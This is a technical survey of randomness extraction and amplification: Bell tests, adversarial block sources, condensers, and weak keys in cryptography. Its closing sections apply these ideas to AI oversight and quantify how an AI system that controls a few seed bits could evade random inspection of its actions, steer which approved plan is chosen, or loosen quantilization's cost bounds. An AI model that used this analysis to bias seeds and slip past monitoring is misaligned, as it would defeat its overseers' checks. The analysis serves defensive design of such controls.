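A Bell test examines how a device's outputs relate to its inputs. The device consists of two boxes. In each round, one box receives a bit x and returns a bit a, and the other receives y and returns b. The boxes are so far apart, and respond so quickly, that light could not carry either input to the other box before that box responds. They win the round if a XOR b equals x AND y, which means their outputs must differ when both inputs are 1 and match otherwise.

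Suppose each box stores its answers in advance. Let a0 and a1 be the first box's answers to inputs 0 and 1, and b0 and b1 the second box's. To win on all four pairs of inputs, the boxes need a0 = b0, a0 = b1, a1 = b0 and a1 ≠ b1. The first three conditions make all the answers equal, which contradicts the fourth. So the boxes lose on at least one pair, and with uniform inputs they win at most 75% of rounds on average.

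Boxes that share entangled quantum particles can win up to 85.4% of the time. A device that replays stored random numbers cannot reliably win more than 75%, so if a device does, some of its answers were not fixed in advance, and even its maker could not have known them all.

The argument so far assumes uniform inputs, which the institution doesn't have. If the inputs come from a Santha–Vazirani source with bias δ, the maker may know which pair is least likely in each round and make the boxes lose only on that pair. That pair's probability can be as low as ((1−δ)/2)², so stored answers can win with probability up to 1 − (1−δ)²/4. For δ = 0.2 this is 84%, still below the quantum maximum, so a Bell test can detect unpredictable answers even with biased inputs.

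### From biased bits to nearly uniform ones

Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner used this possibility in *Free randomness can be amplified* (2012). Their protocol, called randomness amplification, turns bits from a Santha–Vazirani source into nearly uniform bits. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the output is not a function of the source's bits alone.

Colbeck and Renner used a chained Bell test, in which each box has N possible inputs instead of two. The answers should satisfy 2N relations, and stored answers must violate at least one. Entangled boxes violate each with probability sin²(π/(4N)), so these probabilities add up to about π²/(8N). With N = 100 the sum is 1.2%, so at most 1.2% of rounds can have used stored answers. But choosing one of 100 inputs takes about seven source bits, and their biases multiply. According to *Benchmarking weak randomness in Quantum and Natural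 Sources* (2025), the protocol requires each bit's probability to stay within 0.058 of 1/2, so δ must be below 0.116. A later protocol with a different Bell test works for every δ below 1.

Kai-Min Chung, Yaoyun Shi and Xiaodi Wu went further in *Physical Randomness Extractors* (2014). Their method works for any source with enough min-entropy, even if some of its bits are completely fixed:

1. Apply a seeded extractor to the source string with every possible seed. At least one of the outputs is close to uniform, but the user doesn't know which.
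2. Use each output as the input for a separate group of quantum devices, which generate new bits and pass a Bell test.
3. XOR the bits from all the groups.

The group with good input produces bits that are close to uniform even given the bits of all the other groups, so the XOR of all the groups' bits is also close to uniform. The source must be unpredictable to the devices, but an adversary outside them may know it. The method needs many devices, since even a 20-bit extractor seed requires about a million groups.

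### The experiment at ETH Zurich

Early protocols were impractical because they needed many devices, could not tolerate noise, or produced very few bits. Kulikov and colleagues at ETH Zurich carried out a more practical one with two superconducting qubits, kept 30 metres apart and close to absolute zero. Their preprint appeared in December 2024, and *Nature* had published the work by May 2026, according to Nanowerk (2026). The review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) calls it the first experimental realization of device-independent randomness amplification. "Device-independent" means the proof makes no assumptions about how the quantum device works.

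Two commercial random number generators supplied the inputs. The team ran about 1.34 billion rounds in nine hours and measured S = 2.271 on the usual scale. This corresponds to winning about 78.4% of rounds, compared with 75% for S = 2. For biased inputs, they used a related inequality and observed a score of 0.00296, where stored answers score at most 0 on average.

The experiment needed so many rounds because the guaranteed min-entropy is a constant multiple of the number of rounds, n, minus a term of order √n. An earlier experiment with similar hardware had only about a million rounds and S = 2.07. The final step applied a two-source extractor to the boxes' answers and further bits from the commercial generators.

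| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Imperfect bits used | 5,368,709,120 |
| Tolerated probability of a 1 for each bit | 49.25% to 50.75% (δ = 0.015) |
| Output bits | 20,431,465 |
| Distance from uniform | at most 10^−12 |

The generators' manufacturer claims a deviation below 0.001%. If this is right, the tolerated bias leaves a wide margin. Kulikov and colleagues expect that better extractors could raise the tolerated δ above 0.08. They also ran standard statistical tests, which the output passed, but note that such tests do not show how the bits arose.

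The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Each input bit stays within the tolerated bias, even given everything the adversary and the device know beforehand.
- The two boxes can't signal to each other during a round. The team monitored the timing throughout to check this.
- The boxes' answers don't leak to the adversary or influence the generators that supply the extractor's second input.
- The equipment that records the answers and the computer that runs the extractor work correctly.

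The experiment therefore removes the need to trust the quantum hardware, but the institution must still trust the input generators to some extent. If a generator's maker can completely determine even one bit, the generator violates the first assumption.

The improvement is small for a lottery. With δ = 0.015, using four raw bits to choose among 16 options already limits each option's probability to 0.5075^4, or 6.63%, compared with 6.25% in a fair draw. The improvement matters much more for cryptography, because the output remains secret even if the adversary later reads all the input bits. A public source can therefore produce a private key.

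Smaller devices are possible if the user accepts more assumptions. *On-Chip Quantum Randomness Amplification* (2026) describes a protocol in which one part of a device prepares quantum states and another measures them. The protocol again uses some bits of a Santha–Vazirani source as inputs and others as the seed for an extractor. It assumes a limit on the energy of the states instead of requiring distant boxes. It also assumes that the quantum devices don't affect the source's later bits.

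## From 2020: Sources partly written by an adversary who sees only the past

An institution can also rely on the order in which its bits arrive. Suppose ten institutions announce their strings for the lottery one after another. A dishonest one can study all the earlier strings before choosing its own, but it can't see strings that nobody has drawn yet.

Aggarwal, Obremski and colleagues introduced a model of this situation in *How to Extract Useful Randomness from Unreliable Sources* (2020). The source consists of ℓ blocks of n bits each, in a fixed order. At least g blocks are good, meaning they are independent of each other and, unless stated otherwise, uniform. Each remaining block is bad and can be any function of the blocks before it. The adversary knows the function the institution will apply, has unlimited computing power and chooses beforehand which positions are bad.

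This online adversary is weaker than one with last-mover control, who sees every good block before setting the bad ones. If all the bad blocks come at the end, the two adversaries have the same power, but the institution can prepare for this by letting late blocks contribute only a few bits. The online adversary is stronger than bad sources that are independent of the good ones, so the extractors that need only three good sources don't work here.

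Aggarwal and colleagues had two settings in mind. In one, different organizations publicly measure physical phenomena in turn, and some of the instruments are faulty or corrupted. The other is a blockchain, a public ledger to which many participants add blocks of data. Honest participants add some of the blocks, and these often contain unpredictable data, such as a new wallet's identifier. In their model, the adversary cannot influence which honest blocks stay in the chain. An adversary who could discard an honest block after reading it would be more powerful.

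### Extraction fails, but most good blocks can become uniform

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that extraction is impossible in this model. Even if 99% of the blocks are good and uniform, no function can produce even one bit with arbitrarily small error once there are enough blocks. XOR fails if the last block is bad, and reading only the first block fails if that block is bad. Other functions depend less on any single block, but an adversary who controls a fixed share of the blocks can still bias the result.

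They therefore aimed to produce a list of strings, many of them uniform, without knowing which ones. Roughly, the i-th string is the output of an extractor that takes all earlier blocks as its source and block i as its seed. If block i is good, it is independent of everything before it, including the bad blocks. If at least one earlier block is also good, the source has enough min-entropy for the extractor's output to be close to uniform. Only the first good block is lost, so ℓ blocks with g good ones become ℓ − 1 strings, of which g − 1 are nearly uniform and independent.

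This method needs good blocks with a high entropy rate. A modified version works at any constant rate but produces a longer list, whose length is still proportional to ℓ. In later work, Chattopadhyay and colleagues handled good blocks with much less min-entropy by applying a two-source extractor to each block and the w blocks just before it. This loses a good block only if none of the w blocks before it is good, so it loses at most about (ℓ − g + 2)/w good blocks. With 1,000 blocks, 510 of them good, and w = 50, at least 500 of the 999 resulting blocks are good.

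Such a list is enough when a task needs only one uniform string and the bad ones do no harm. For example, an algorithm that searches for a solution can run once on each string, because the user can check every answer. Aggarwal and colleagues also used the list for commitments, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. In some commitment schemes, the receiver first sends a random string, which prevents the sender from changing the message later. With a list in place of that single string, the sender commits to the same message once for each string and can't change it if at least one string is uniform.

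Running a seeded extractor with every seed on a single weak source also yields a list, but the list needs on the order of 1/ε² strings for an error of ε, or about 10^24 for an error of 2^−40. In the block model, the list's length doesn't depend on the error. That list still doesn't give the lottery a fair selection seed, because the institution doesn't know which strings are uniform, and any rule for combining them is again a fixed function of the blocks.

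### Condensers as the next best aim

A condenser for a class of sources is a function whose output, for every source in the class, is within statistical distance ε of some distribution with min-entropy at least k′. If the output has m bits, its entropy rate is k′/m and its deficiency is m − k′. An extractor is a condenser whose output has deficiency 0.

Condensers are the next best aim because any event is at most 2^d times as likely on an output with deficiency d as on uniform bits, apart from the added error ε. A randomized algorithm can therefore run directly on the condensed string if its error on uniform bits is well below 2^−d.

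No function can reduce the deficiency of every source of high min-entropy. Suppose a function maps n bits to m bits, with m at most n. At least 2^(n−d) inputs map to the 2^(m−d) most common outputs. A source uniform on 2^(n−d) of these inputs has deficiency d, and the function's output has deficiency at least d because it takes at most 2^(m−d) values. Condensing is possible in the block model only because the good blocks are independent of all the blocks before them.

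### The threshold at one half

Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach showed in *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* that if exactly half of the blocks are good, the output rate can't exceed 1/2 by more than a vanishing amount. They also showed that if more than half are good and the blocks are long enough, a condenser exists whose output has a deficiency of order log(m/ε).

The limit is easiest to derive for two blocks, one of them good. Let f be any function from the two blocks to m bits. One of two cases applies:

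- For some value of the first block, f can produce at most 2^(m/2) different outputs. The adversary makes the first block bad and fixes it at this value. At most 2^(m/2) outputs remain possible, so the output's min-entropy is at most m/2.
- For every value of the first block, f can produce more than 2^(m/2) outputs. Draw 5 × 2^(m/2) target outputs at random. For any given first block, all of the targets are out of reach with probability at most e^−5, or 0.7%. Some set of targets is therefore within reach from more than 99% of the first blocks. The adversary makes the second block bad and hits a target whenever it can, so almost all of the probability falls on about 2^(m/2) outputs.

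If five of the ten blocks are good, the adversary can control either the first five or the last five, and the same argument applies to the two halves.

When two of three blocks are good, a randomly chosen function fails, because the adversary can usually use a bad third block to force any output. The condenser instead applies a two-source extractor, with the first two blocks as one source and a short prefix of the third as the other. If the third block is good, at least one of the first two is also good, so the extractor has two independent sources. If the third block is bad, the first two are uniform, and the adversary controls only the few bits in the prefix. The extractor must also not map too many inputs to any one output, so that these few bits can't make any output very likely.

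With blocks of a million bits and an error of 0.01, the prefix has about 110 bits, and the output has nearly a million bits with a deficiency of at most a few hundred. That gives no guarantee for a lottery over 16 options, because a deficiency of four is enough to let one option win every time. But the output is good enough for a randomized algorithm that errs at most 25% of the time. A majority vote over about 1,300 runs reduces the algorithm's error on uniform bits to 2^−230, which is low enough to tolerate a deficiency of a little over 220.

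The condenser must have some error to achieve a rate above g/ℓ, the rate of the raw blocks. With single-bit blocks and m output bits, some output has probability at least 2^−m when all blocks are good. By the theorem of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial, some coalition can raise this to at least 2^(−m × g/ℓ), so a condenser with zero error has a rate of at most g/ℓ. Allowing a small error lets the condenser ignore rare cases in which the adversary has unusual power.

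### An explicit condenser

The condenser for more than half good blocks relied on extractors that exist but that nobody could construct in general, and the blocks had to be exponentially long in ℓ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their construction for 51% good blocks works as follows:

1. Split the blocks into a first and a second half of ℓ/2 blocks each.
2. Use a short prefix of every block in the first half to select a committee of order log(ℓ/ε) blocks from the second half.
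3. Use short prefixes of the committee's blocks to select a smaller committee from among them, with order log((log ℓ)/ε) members.
4. Take a new string from each member of the smaller committee, using bits that played no part in step 3. Each string is shorter than the previous member's by a constant factor.
5. Apply a seeded extractor to the entire first half with each of these strings as its seed, and XOR the outputs.

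If 51% of the blocks are good, at least 2% of the positions hold a good block in both halves. The selection in steps 2 and 3 approximately preserves this share, so with high probability the smaller committee has at least one good member.

Suppose the third member of the smaller committee is good. The adversary may have chosen the first two members' strings knowing all of the first half, but these strings are short, so the first half keeps most of its min-entropy given them. The third string is uniform and independent of everything before it. If the later strings were also uniform, the XOR would be close to uniform.

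In reality, the later strings may be bad and depend on everything before them. Let b be their total length. Uniform strings would match the adversary's choice with probability 2^−b, so the adversary can make any event at most 2^b times as likely as uniform strings would. The output therefore loses at most b bits of min-entropy, and the error grows by a factor of at most 2^b. Because the strings shrink so quickly, the third is long enough to make the extractor's original error much smaller than 2^−b.

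The same argument applies to the bits used in step 3. They come from the committee that later supplies the seeds, which could create harmful dependence, but they are few enough that the proof can treat them all as chosen by the adversary.

The shrinking lengths are also why the committees are necessary. With t members, the first string must be longer than the last by a factor of C^t, for some constant C. If every block in the second half supplied a string, n would have to be exponential in ℓ. With the smaller committee, n only needs to be at least ((log ℓ)/ε)^C, for another constant C. The output has about 0.001 × ℓn bits, with a deficiency of at most ((log ℓ)/ε)^C × log n.

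For long blocks the deficiency is a tiny share of the output, but the theorem gives no value for C. If C were 5, a source of 1,000 blocks with an error of 0.01 would need about 10^15 bits per block. The version without committees needs n to be exponential in ℓ but only proportional to log(1/ε), so it is better when there are few blocks and the error must be very small.

Much shorter blocks are possible in principle. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that when each block has 10,000 bits and 51% of the blocks are good, a condenser with an output rate of 0.99 exists, however large ℓ is. This condenser needs a seeded condenser with a shorter seed than any known construction allows. They leave open whether similar condensers exist for very short blocks, such as single bits.

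### Five blocks, two of them good

When fewer than half of the blocks are good, the best possible output rate is 1/⌊ℓ/g⌋, where ⌊ℓ/g⌋ is ℓ/g rounded down to a whole number. With five blocks, two of them good, ℓ/g is 2.5, so the best rate is 1/2, compared with 2/5 for the raw blocks.

No function can do better, because the adversary may control either the first three of the five blocks or the last two, but not both groups. This leaves at least two good blocks, as the model requires. The groups then act as two long blocks, one of them good, so the rate can't exceed 1/2.

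A condenser can reach this limit by producing two strings of equal length:

- The first string comes from the first two blocks and short prefixes of the last three.
- The second string comes from the last three blocks alone, with the condenser for two good blocks out of three.

If the first two blocks are both good, the adversary controls only the short prefixes. If only one of them is good, so is one of the last three, which is enough for a two-source extractor. In both cases, the first string has almost full min-entropy. If the first two blocks are both bad, two of the last three are good, so the second string has almost full min-entropy. The institution doesn't know which string is better, but together they have a min-entropy rate of about 1/2.

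Even this modest improvement is impossible when the adversary chooses the bad blocks after seeing all the good ones. *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* also proves that, in this case, no function can raise the rate above g/ℓ with a small error. The table gives the best possible rates for long blocks, ignoring small terms.

| Good blocks | Rate of the raw blocks | Best rate, online adversary | Best rate, last-mover control |
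|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | almost 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | almost 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

### Online influence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues defined online influence to measure how far an online adversary can bias the output of a function that maps ℓ bits to one bit. For any fixed values of the bits before bit i, the function has one probability of outputting 1 if bit i is 1 and another if bit i is 0, when the later bits are random. The online influence of bit i is the absolute difference between these probabilities, averaged over random values of the earlier bits. An adversary who controls only bit i can raise the probability of either output by half the bit's online influence.

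For XOR, the last bit has online influence 1, and every earlier bit has online influence 0 because a later fair bit hides its effect. Under the classical definition, where the adversary sees all the other bits, every bit of an XOR has influence 1. The two definitions agree for monotone functions such as majority.

The address function shows how much the order of the bits can limit the adversary. Its first 10 input bits give the address of one of the next 1,024 bits, and it outputs the bit at that address. The address bits have no online influence, because the adversary sets them before seeing the data bits. Each data bit has online influence 1/1,024. By the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial, no fair function of n bits can keep every classical influence within a constant multiple of 1/n as n grows.

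The ten institutions could use the same idea. The first institution picks one of the other nine at random to supply the selection seed. If only the first institution is dishonest, the draw is still fair, since the first institution can't see the later strings. If only one of the others is dishonest, it supplies the seed with probability 1/9, so its favourite option wins with probability 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/16, or 16.7%. With XOR, a dishonest last institution could make its favourite win every time. But if the first institution and one other collude, they control the draw.

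Even the best function leaves some online influence. If a fair function outputs −1 or +1, its expected output starts at 0 and ends at −1 or +1 once all the bits have arrived, so its final square is 1. Each bit moves the expected output up or down by the same amount, with equal probability, so the average squares of these steps add up to 1. No step is larger than 1, so each step's square is at most its size, and the average sizes add up to at least 1. The average size of step i is the online influence of bit i, so at least one of the ℓ bits has an online influence of at least 1/ℓ.

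We can again build a coalition by adding such bits one at a time. Each added bit raises the probability of the desired output by about 1/(2ℓ), so adding 3% of the ℓ bits raises it by about 1.5 percentage points. This gives the limit proved by Chattopadhyay and colleagues that no extractor for single-bit blocks has an error below 0.01 if only 97% of the bits are good.

### Extractors from leader election

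Extraction is possible if the share of bad blocks shrinks as ℓ grows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtained such extractors from leader-election protocols like Feige's lightest-bin protocol. Suppose a protocol for 1,000 players takes four rounds, with one bit per player in each round. The extractor uses a source of 5,000 bits:

1. Treat the first 1,000 bits as the players' messages in round 1, the next 1,000 as round 2, and so on for all four rounds.
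2. Work out which player the protocol elects.
3. Output that player's bit from the last 1,000.

In the extractor, a bad bit depends only on earlier bits, so the adversary knows less than the protocol's dishonest players, who may see all the honest messages of a round before sending their own. If the elected player's final bit is good, it is uniform, because it comes after the election and is independent of it.

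Feige's bound alone would leave the extractor with a large error, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined his protocol with Alon and Naor's to make the leader honest with probability close to 1.

The number of rounds determines how many bad bits the extractor can tolerate. With one-bit messages, the election takes about log ℓ rounds, so ℓ bits are enough for only about ℓ/log ℓ players. The adversary can give each bad bit to a different player, so the extractor tolerates on the order of ℓ/log ℓ bad bits. With blocks of at least log ℓ bits, about log* ℓ rounds are enough, and the tolerance rises to order ℓ/log* ℓ. The output is then an entire block rather than one bit. The error is 1% in both cases.

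The table compares these results with those for last-mover control, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues list them. It omits constant factors, which may be large.

| Blocks | Adversary | Known extractors tolerate | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bits | last-mover control | ℓ/(log ℓ)² | ℓ/log ℓ |
| Single bits | online | ℓ/log ℓ | ℓ |
| At least log ℓ bits | last-mover control | ℓ/(log ℓ)² | ℓ |
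| At least log ℓ bits | online | ℓ/log* ℓ | ℓ |

For longer blocks and last-mover control, the 2026 theorem of Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani has since lowered the limit to order ℓ/√(log ℓ).

For a million blocks, ℓ/log* ℓ is 200,000 and ℓ/(log ℓ)² is 2,500. But the tolerances in the theorems are smaller than these figures by an unspecified constant factor, so an institution can't use the theorems to decide how many dishonest participants it can accept.

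### Blocks that cannot see each other

An institution that can keep some blocks hidden from each other can do much better. *Complete Characterization of Randomness Extraction from DAG-Correlated Sources* (Aggarwal, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a directed graph without cycles to describe which blocks a bad block can depend on, namely all those with a path to it. The paper determines exactly how many bad blocks an extractor can tolerate for a fixed graph and growing block length.

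The output can be exactly uniform despite t bad blocks if and only if the graph contains t + 1 blocks, none of which can depend on another. XORing those blocks then gives a uniform output, because at least one of them is good and no bad one depends on it.

If a negligible error is acceptable, the limit on the number of bad blocks is the graph's resilience. Each set of blocks has a value equal to its size minus 1, minus the largest number of other blocks in the set that any member can see. The resilience is the highest of these values. If ten institutions announce their strings one after another, the last member of any set sees all the others, so the resilience is 0. Even one bad block then leaves an error of at least n^−c, for some constant c. If five institutions submit sealed strings, which are opened before the other five submit theirs, the resilience is 4. If all ten submit sealed strings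 at once, it is 9.

Some arrangements tolerate more bad blocks when a small error is allowed. Suppose six institutions form three pairs, and in each pair the second institution sees the first one's string, but no institution sees another pair's strings. XOR tolerates two bad blocks, but the arrangement's resilience is 4. If only two blocks are good, they belong either to the same pair, which is then completely uniform, or to different pairs, which then act as two independent weak sources.

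## How far partial control of a seed can shift a random selection

Random selection can limit what an AI system achieves by proposing a harmful plan. Suppose the system proposes many plans, a safety check approves some of them, and a random seed selects which approved plan to carry out. Even if the check approves a flawed plan, that plan is carried out only if the seed selects it. This protection weakens if the AI system or its operator controls part of the seed. By the 2^d rule, an event with probability p under fair bits has probability at most 2^d × p under a seed with entropy deficiency d.

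### What each kind of control achieves

Suppose the check has approved 16 plans, and a seed of four raw bits picks one. A party that sets two of the bits needs only the other two to match its target, so the target's probability rises from 1/16 to 1/4. This is the largest increase the rule allows for a deficiency of 2.

When the party sets its bits can matter only if there are several targets. Suppose plans 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 are flawed, so a fair draw picks a flawed plan 25% of the time. In each of these numbers, the last two bits repeat the first two. If the party sets the last two bits in advance, the first two match them with probability 1/4, the same as in a fair draw. If it sets them after seeing the first two, the deficiency is still 2, but the party can copy those bits and get a flawed plan every time.

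A party may also bias every bit slightly. If a ten-bit seed selects one of 1,024 plans and the bias is δ = 0.1, each bit takes the value the party wants with probability 0.55. The target plan is then selected with probability 0.55^10, about 2.6 (1.1^10) times its fair probability. The deficiency is 10 × log2(1.1), or about 1.4 bits.

The deficiencies from the two kinds of control add. If the party sets two of the ten bits and biases the other eight, its target becomes 4 × 1.1^8, or about 8.6, times as likely. Dodis and Yao study such mixed sources in *Privacy with Imperfect Randomness*, where the party can see earlier bits before choosing which bits to set. The limit of 8.6 still holds, because no string can benefit from more than two set bits.

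Suppose the institution hashes a long seed to pick the plan, and the party sets b bits of the seed after seeing all the others. The party can compute the result for each of the 2^b settings and submit the one it likes best. If the hash function behaves like a random table, and a fair draw would land in the party's target set with probability p, the party can hit that set with probability 1 − (1−p)^(2^b).

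| Fair probability of the targets | 2 bits set last | 4 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 23% | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 65% |

As long as 2^b × p is well below 1, the party comes very close to the limit of the 2^d rule. Limited computing power can restrict the party further. If the hash function is so slow that the party can evaluate it only eight times before the deadline, its target plan out of 16 is selected at most about 40% of the time, however many bits the party controls.

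An institution can also use the rule to work out how much control it can tolerate. To keep the probability of an event with fair probability p at or below t, the deficiency d must be at most log2(t/p). If one of 1,024 approved plans has a hidden flaw and the institution accepts a 1% chance of picking it, d can be up to 3.3, so the party may control three bits. With one flawed plan among 16 and a limit of 10%, d can be at most 0.68, so the party may not control even one bit. Adding plans to the list helps only if it reduces the share of flawed ones.

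### Rare events and fair choices

A source that keeps rare events rare may not keep a yes-or-no choice fair. With a deficiency of 1, a plan that should win once in a million draws wins at most twice in a million. But for every yes-or-no function of the seed, some source with the same deficiency always produces the same answer. Even in a Santha–Vazirani source, where no bit is ever fixed, a party can give one of the two answers a probability of at least (1+δ)/2, whatever function the institution uses. To keep a yes-or-no choice within one percentage point of fair, the institution needs a source with δ of at most 0.02.

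The 2^d rule gives no useful limit when the party wants an outcome that is already likely, such as escaping a random inspection. Suppose a hashed seed selects 5% of an AI system's actions for inspection. Inspection is rare, but the party wants to escape it, which already has a probability of 95%. If the party sets one bit of the seed last, an action is inspected only if both settings of that bit select it. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so one bit of control makes an inspection 20 times less likely.

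### What cryptography can do with weak bits

In cryptography, Dodis and Yu call an application an unpredictability application if the attacker must do something that is nearly impossible under a fair key, such as forging a signature. The attacker's chance of success is never negative, so partial control of the key can multiply it by at most 2^d.

One example is a one-time authentication code, which lets a receiver check that nobody has altered a message. The key consists of two elements a and b of a finite field, and the sender attaches the tag a × x + b to the message x. If a and b have 128 bits each, a forger succeeds with probability 2^−128 under a uniform key. If the key's deficiency is 40, that probability is at most 2^−88, which is still negligible.

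According to Dodis and Yao, Santha–Vazirani bits are enough for authentication codes and, under suitable hardness assumptions, for signatures. But no encryption scheme that takes its keys from such a source can guarantee that an eavesdropper distinguishes an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with an advantage below δ/2. For a one-bit message and an n-bit key, one can derive this limit as follows:

1. The receiver must be able to decrypt, so every key gives different ciphertexts for 0 and 1.
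2. Toss a coin for every possible ciphertext to define a yes-or-no test. For any given key, the test gives different results on the two ciphertexts with probability 1/2. Some test therefore distinguishes them for at least half of all keys.
3. Let G be the set of keys for which this test outputs 1 on the encrypted 1 and 0 on the encrypted 0. Let B be the set of keys for which it does the opposite. Suppose that G is at least as large as B.
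4. Use the source from the short proof of the Santha–Vazirani theorem, which gives half of the strings probability (1+δ)/2^n and the rest (1−δ)/2^n. If G contains at most half of the keys, choose the favoured half so that it includes all of G and none of B. The probability of G then exceeds that of B by at least δ × (|G| + |B|)/2^n, which is at least δ/2. If G is larger, favour half of the keys, all from G, and the difference is at least δ.
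5. The test therefore outputs 1 more often on an encrypted 1 than on an encrypted 0, by at least δ/2.

For δ = 0.1, the eavesdropper's advantage is at least five percentage points, however long the key is. The corresponding lower bounds are δ/4 for commitments and δ/(2T) for sharing a secret bit among T people. An adversary's influence grows quickly if it can also set individual bits. With δ = 0.1 and 30 bits that it can set as they arrive, it can make any yes-or-no function give one particular answer with probability at least 75%.

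Computational assumptions don't remove the impossibility, which *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness*, by Dodis, Ong and colleagues, extends to computationally secure encryption and to commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure two-party computation. *On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography* shows that an attacker who tampers with each random bit with probability p can break any encryption scheme with probability p, but that designers can make signatures resilient if one-way functions exist. Bosley and Dodis showed that if a source can supply keys for perfectly or almost perfectly secure encryption of messages longer than a few bits, a fixed function can extract from it nearly as many uniform bits as the message contains.

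Some forms of encryption, like authentication, can tolerate partial control of the seed. Dodis and Yu prove a bound for a quantity f that can be negative. With deficiency d, the absolute value of its average is at most √(2^d × A), where A is the average of f² under fair bits. For a fair yes-or-no choice with values +1 and −1, A is 1, so the bound allows any outcome. For some forms of encryption, however, A is tiny, so the bound is small when d is small.

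Suppose an encryption scheme mixes fresh random bits into every ciphertext, and an attacker does slightly better than guessing on some keys and slightly worse on others, so that its average advantage is zero. A second attacker can run the first one twice with the same key. In the trial run, it prepares the challenge itself, so it can check the first attacker's answer. In the real run, it keeps the first attacker's answer if the trial answer was right and reverses it otherwise. If the first attacker has an advantage of f on a key, the second has an advantage of 2f², which is never negative. Because the scheme is secure against the second attacker under a uniform key, the average of f² over uniform keys must be small.

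For example, if no attacker with the necessary resources has an advantage above 2^−80 under a uniform key, then A is at most 2^−81. With a deficiency of 20, the first attacker's advantage is at most 2^−30.5, or less than one in a billion. This doesn't contradict the limit of δ/2, because here only the key is weak and the fresh bits are uniform. *Optimal Overcoming Weak Expectations* (Skorski, 2017) showed that smooth collision entropy, a measure based on collision probability that ignores a small error, is exactly what a key needs for applications of this kind.

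Differential privacy is another partial exception. It protects individual records by adding noise to published statistics, so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Dodis and Yao recall that a specially designed mechanism achieves this with Santha–Vazirani bits, though it adds more noise. But they prove that if all we know about a source is that its min-entropy is six bits below the maximum, no mechanism for counting records can both guarantee this level of privacy and have an average error of 1/ε when run with fair bits. A limit on the bias of every bit can therefore be more useful than a limit on the total entropy deficiency.

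### Quantilization with a biased seed

Quantilization is a proposal for AI systems that deliberately choose at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the 2016 paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed it. A system that always picks the action with the highest expected utility may find an action that exploits an error in its utility function. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top share q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), in proportion to the base distribution.

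*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that quantilization makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if no action has a negative cost, the average cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's average, even if nobody knows the costs. This factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

This assumes a fair draw. With a seed of deficiency d, the limit becomes 2^d/q:

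1. Let C be the average cost under the base distribution. With a fair seed, the quantilizer's average cost is at most C/q.
2. A fixed map takes every seed to an action, so every seed has a cost, and this cost is never negative.
3. By the 2^d rule for averages, a seed of deficiency d raises the average cost to at most 2^d times its value under a fair seed, which gives 2^d × C/q.

For example, suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to 10,240 actions, and a quantilizer uses a ten-bit seed to pick one of the best 1,024. One of those 1,024 would be catastrophic. Its probability is 1/10,240 under the base distribution and 1/1,024 under the quantilizer. A party that sets three bits of the seed can raise the quantilizer's probability of choosing it to 1/128, which is 80 times the base probability, or 2^3/0.1.

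Control of three bits thus weakens the cost guarantee as much as reducing q from 0.1 to 0.0125. But reducing q raises the expected utility of the selected action, while the party selects whatever it prefers among the top 10%. An institution that expects to lose control of three bits and wants to keep the factor at 100 can set q to 0.08 instead of 0.01, but it gives up some expected utility.

### What the cost bound assumes

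The bound of 2^d/q requires costs that are never negative. Otherwise, large harms and large benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer may keep the harms without the benefits. Carey divides the true value of an action into the reward that the designer wrote down and an implicit part that the designer left out. Suppose the implicit part is never above c and averages at least −k under the base distribution. Then c minus the implicit part is never negative and averages at most k + c. With a biased seed, the implicit part therefore averages at least

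c − 2^d × (k + c)/q.

With k = 1, c = 0 and q = 0.1, this is −10 for a fair seed and −20 for a seed with a deficiency of 1. If an action can have an implicit benefit of up to c = 5, the figures fall to −55 and −115. If the benefit has no upper limit, there is no guarantee, even with a fair seed.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. They earned more true reward than systems trained to maximize a flawed reward, although the theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The strictest quantilizer did much better at hopping than a system that simply imitated the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. A learned quantilizer only approximates the distribution in the theorem, so the factor of 1/q may not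 hold exactly even if no one tampers with the seed.

The map from seeds to actions must also be fixed before anyone can predict the seed. If the party can number the 16 approved plans after seeing the seed, it can give its favourite the winning number, even if the seed is perfectly fair. Similarly, if the institution hashes the seed together with the text of each plan and picks the plan with the lowest result, a party that knows the seed can reword its plan until it wins.

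The fair probability p must also be correct. If eight of the 16 approved plans are versions of the same flawed plan, a fair draw selects that plan half the time, and a party that sets one bit of the seed may be able to select it every time. An uneven map from seeds to plans also makes some plans more likely than others. For example, if a four-bit seed picks one of ten plans by the remainder after division by ten, plans 0 to 5 each have probability 1/8 and plans 6 to 9 each have only 1/16. With a 64-bit seed, this difference is negligible.

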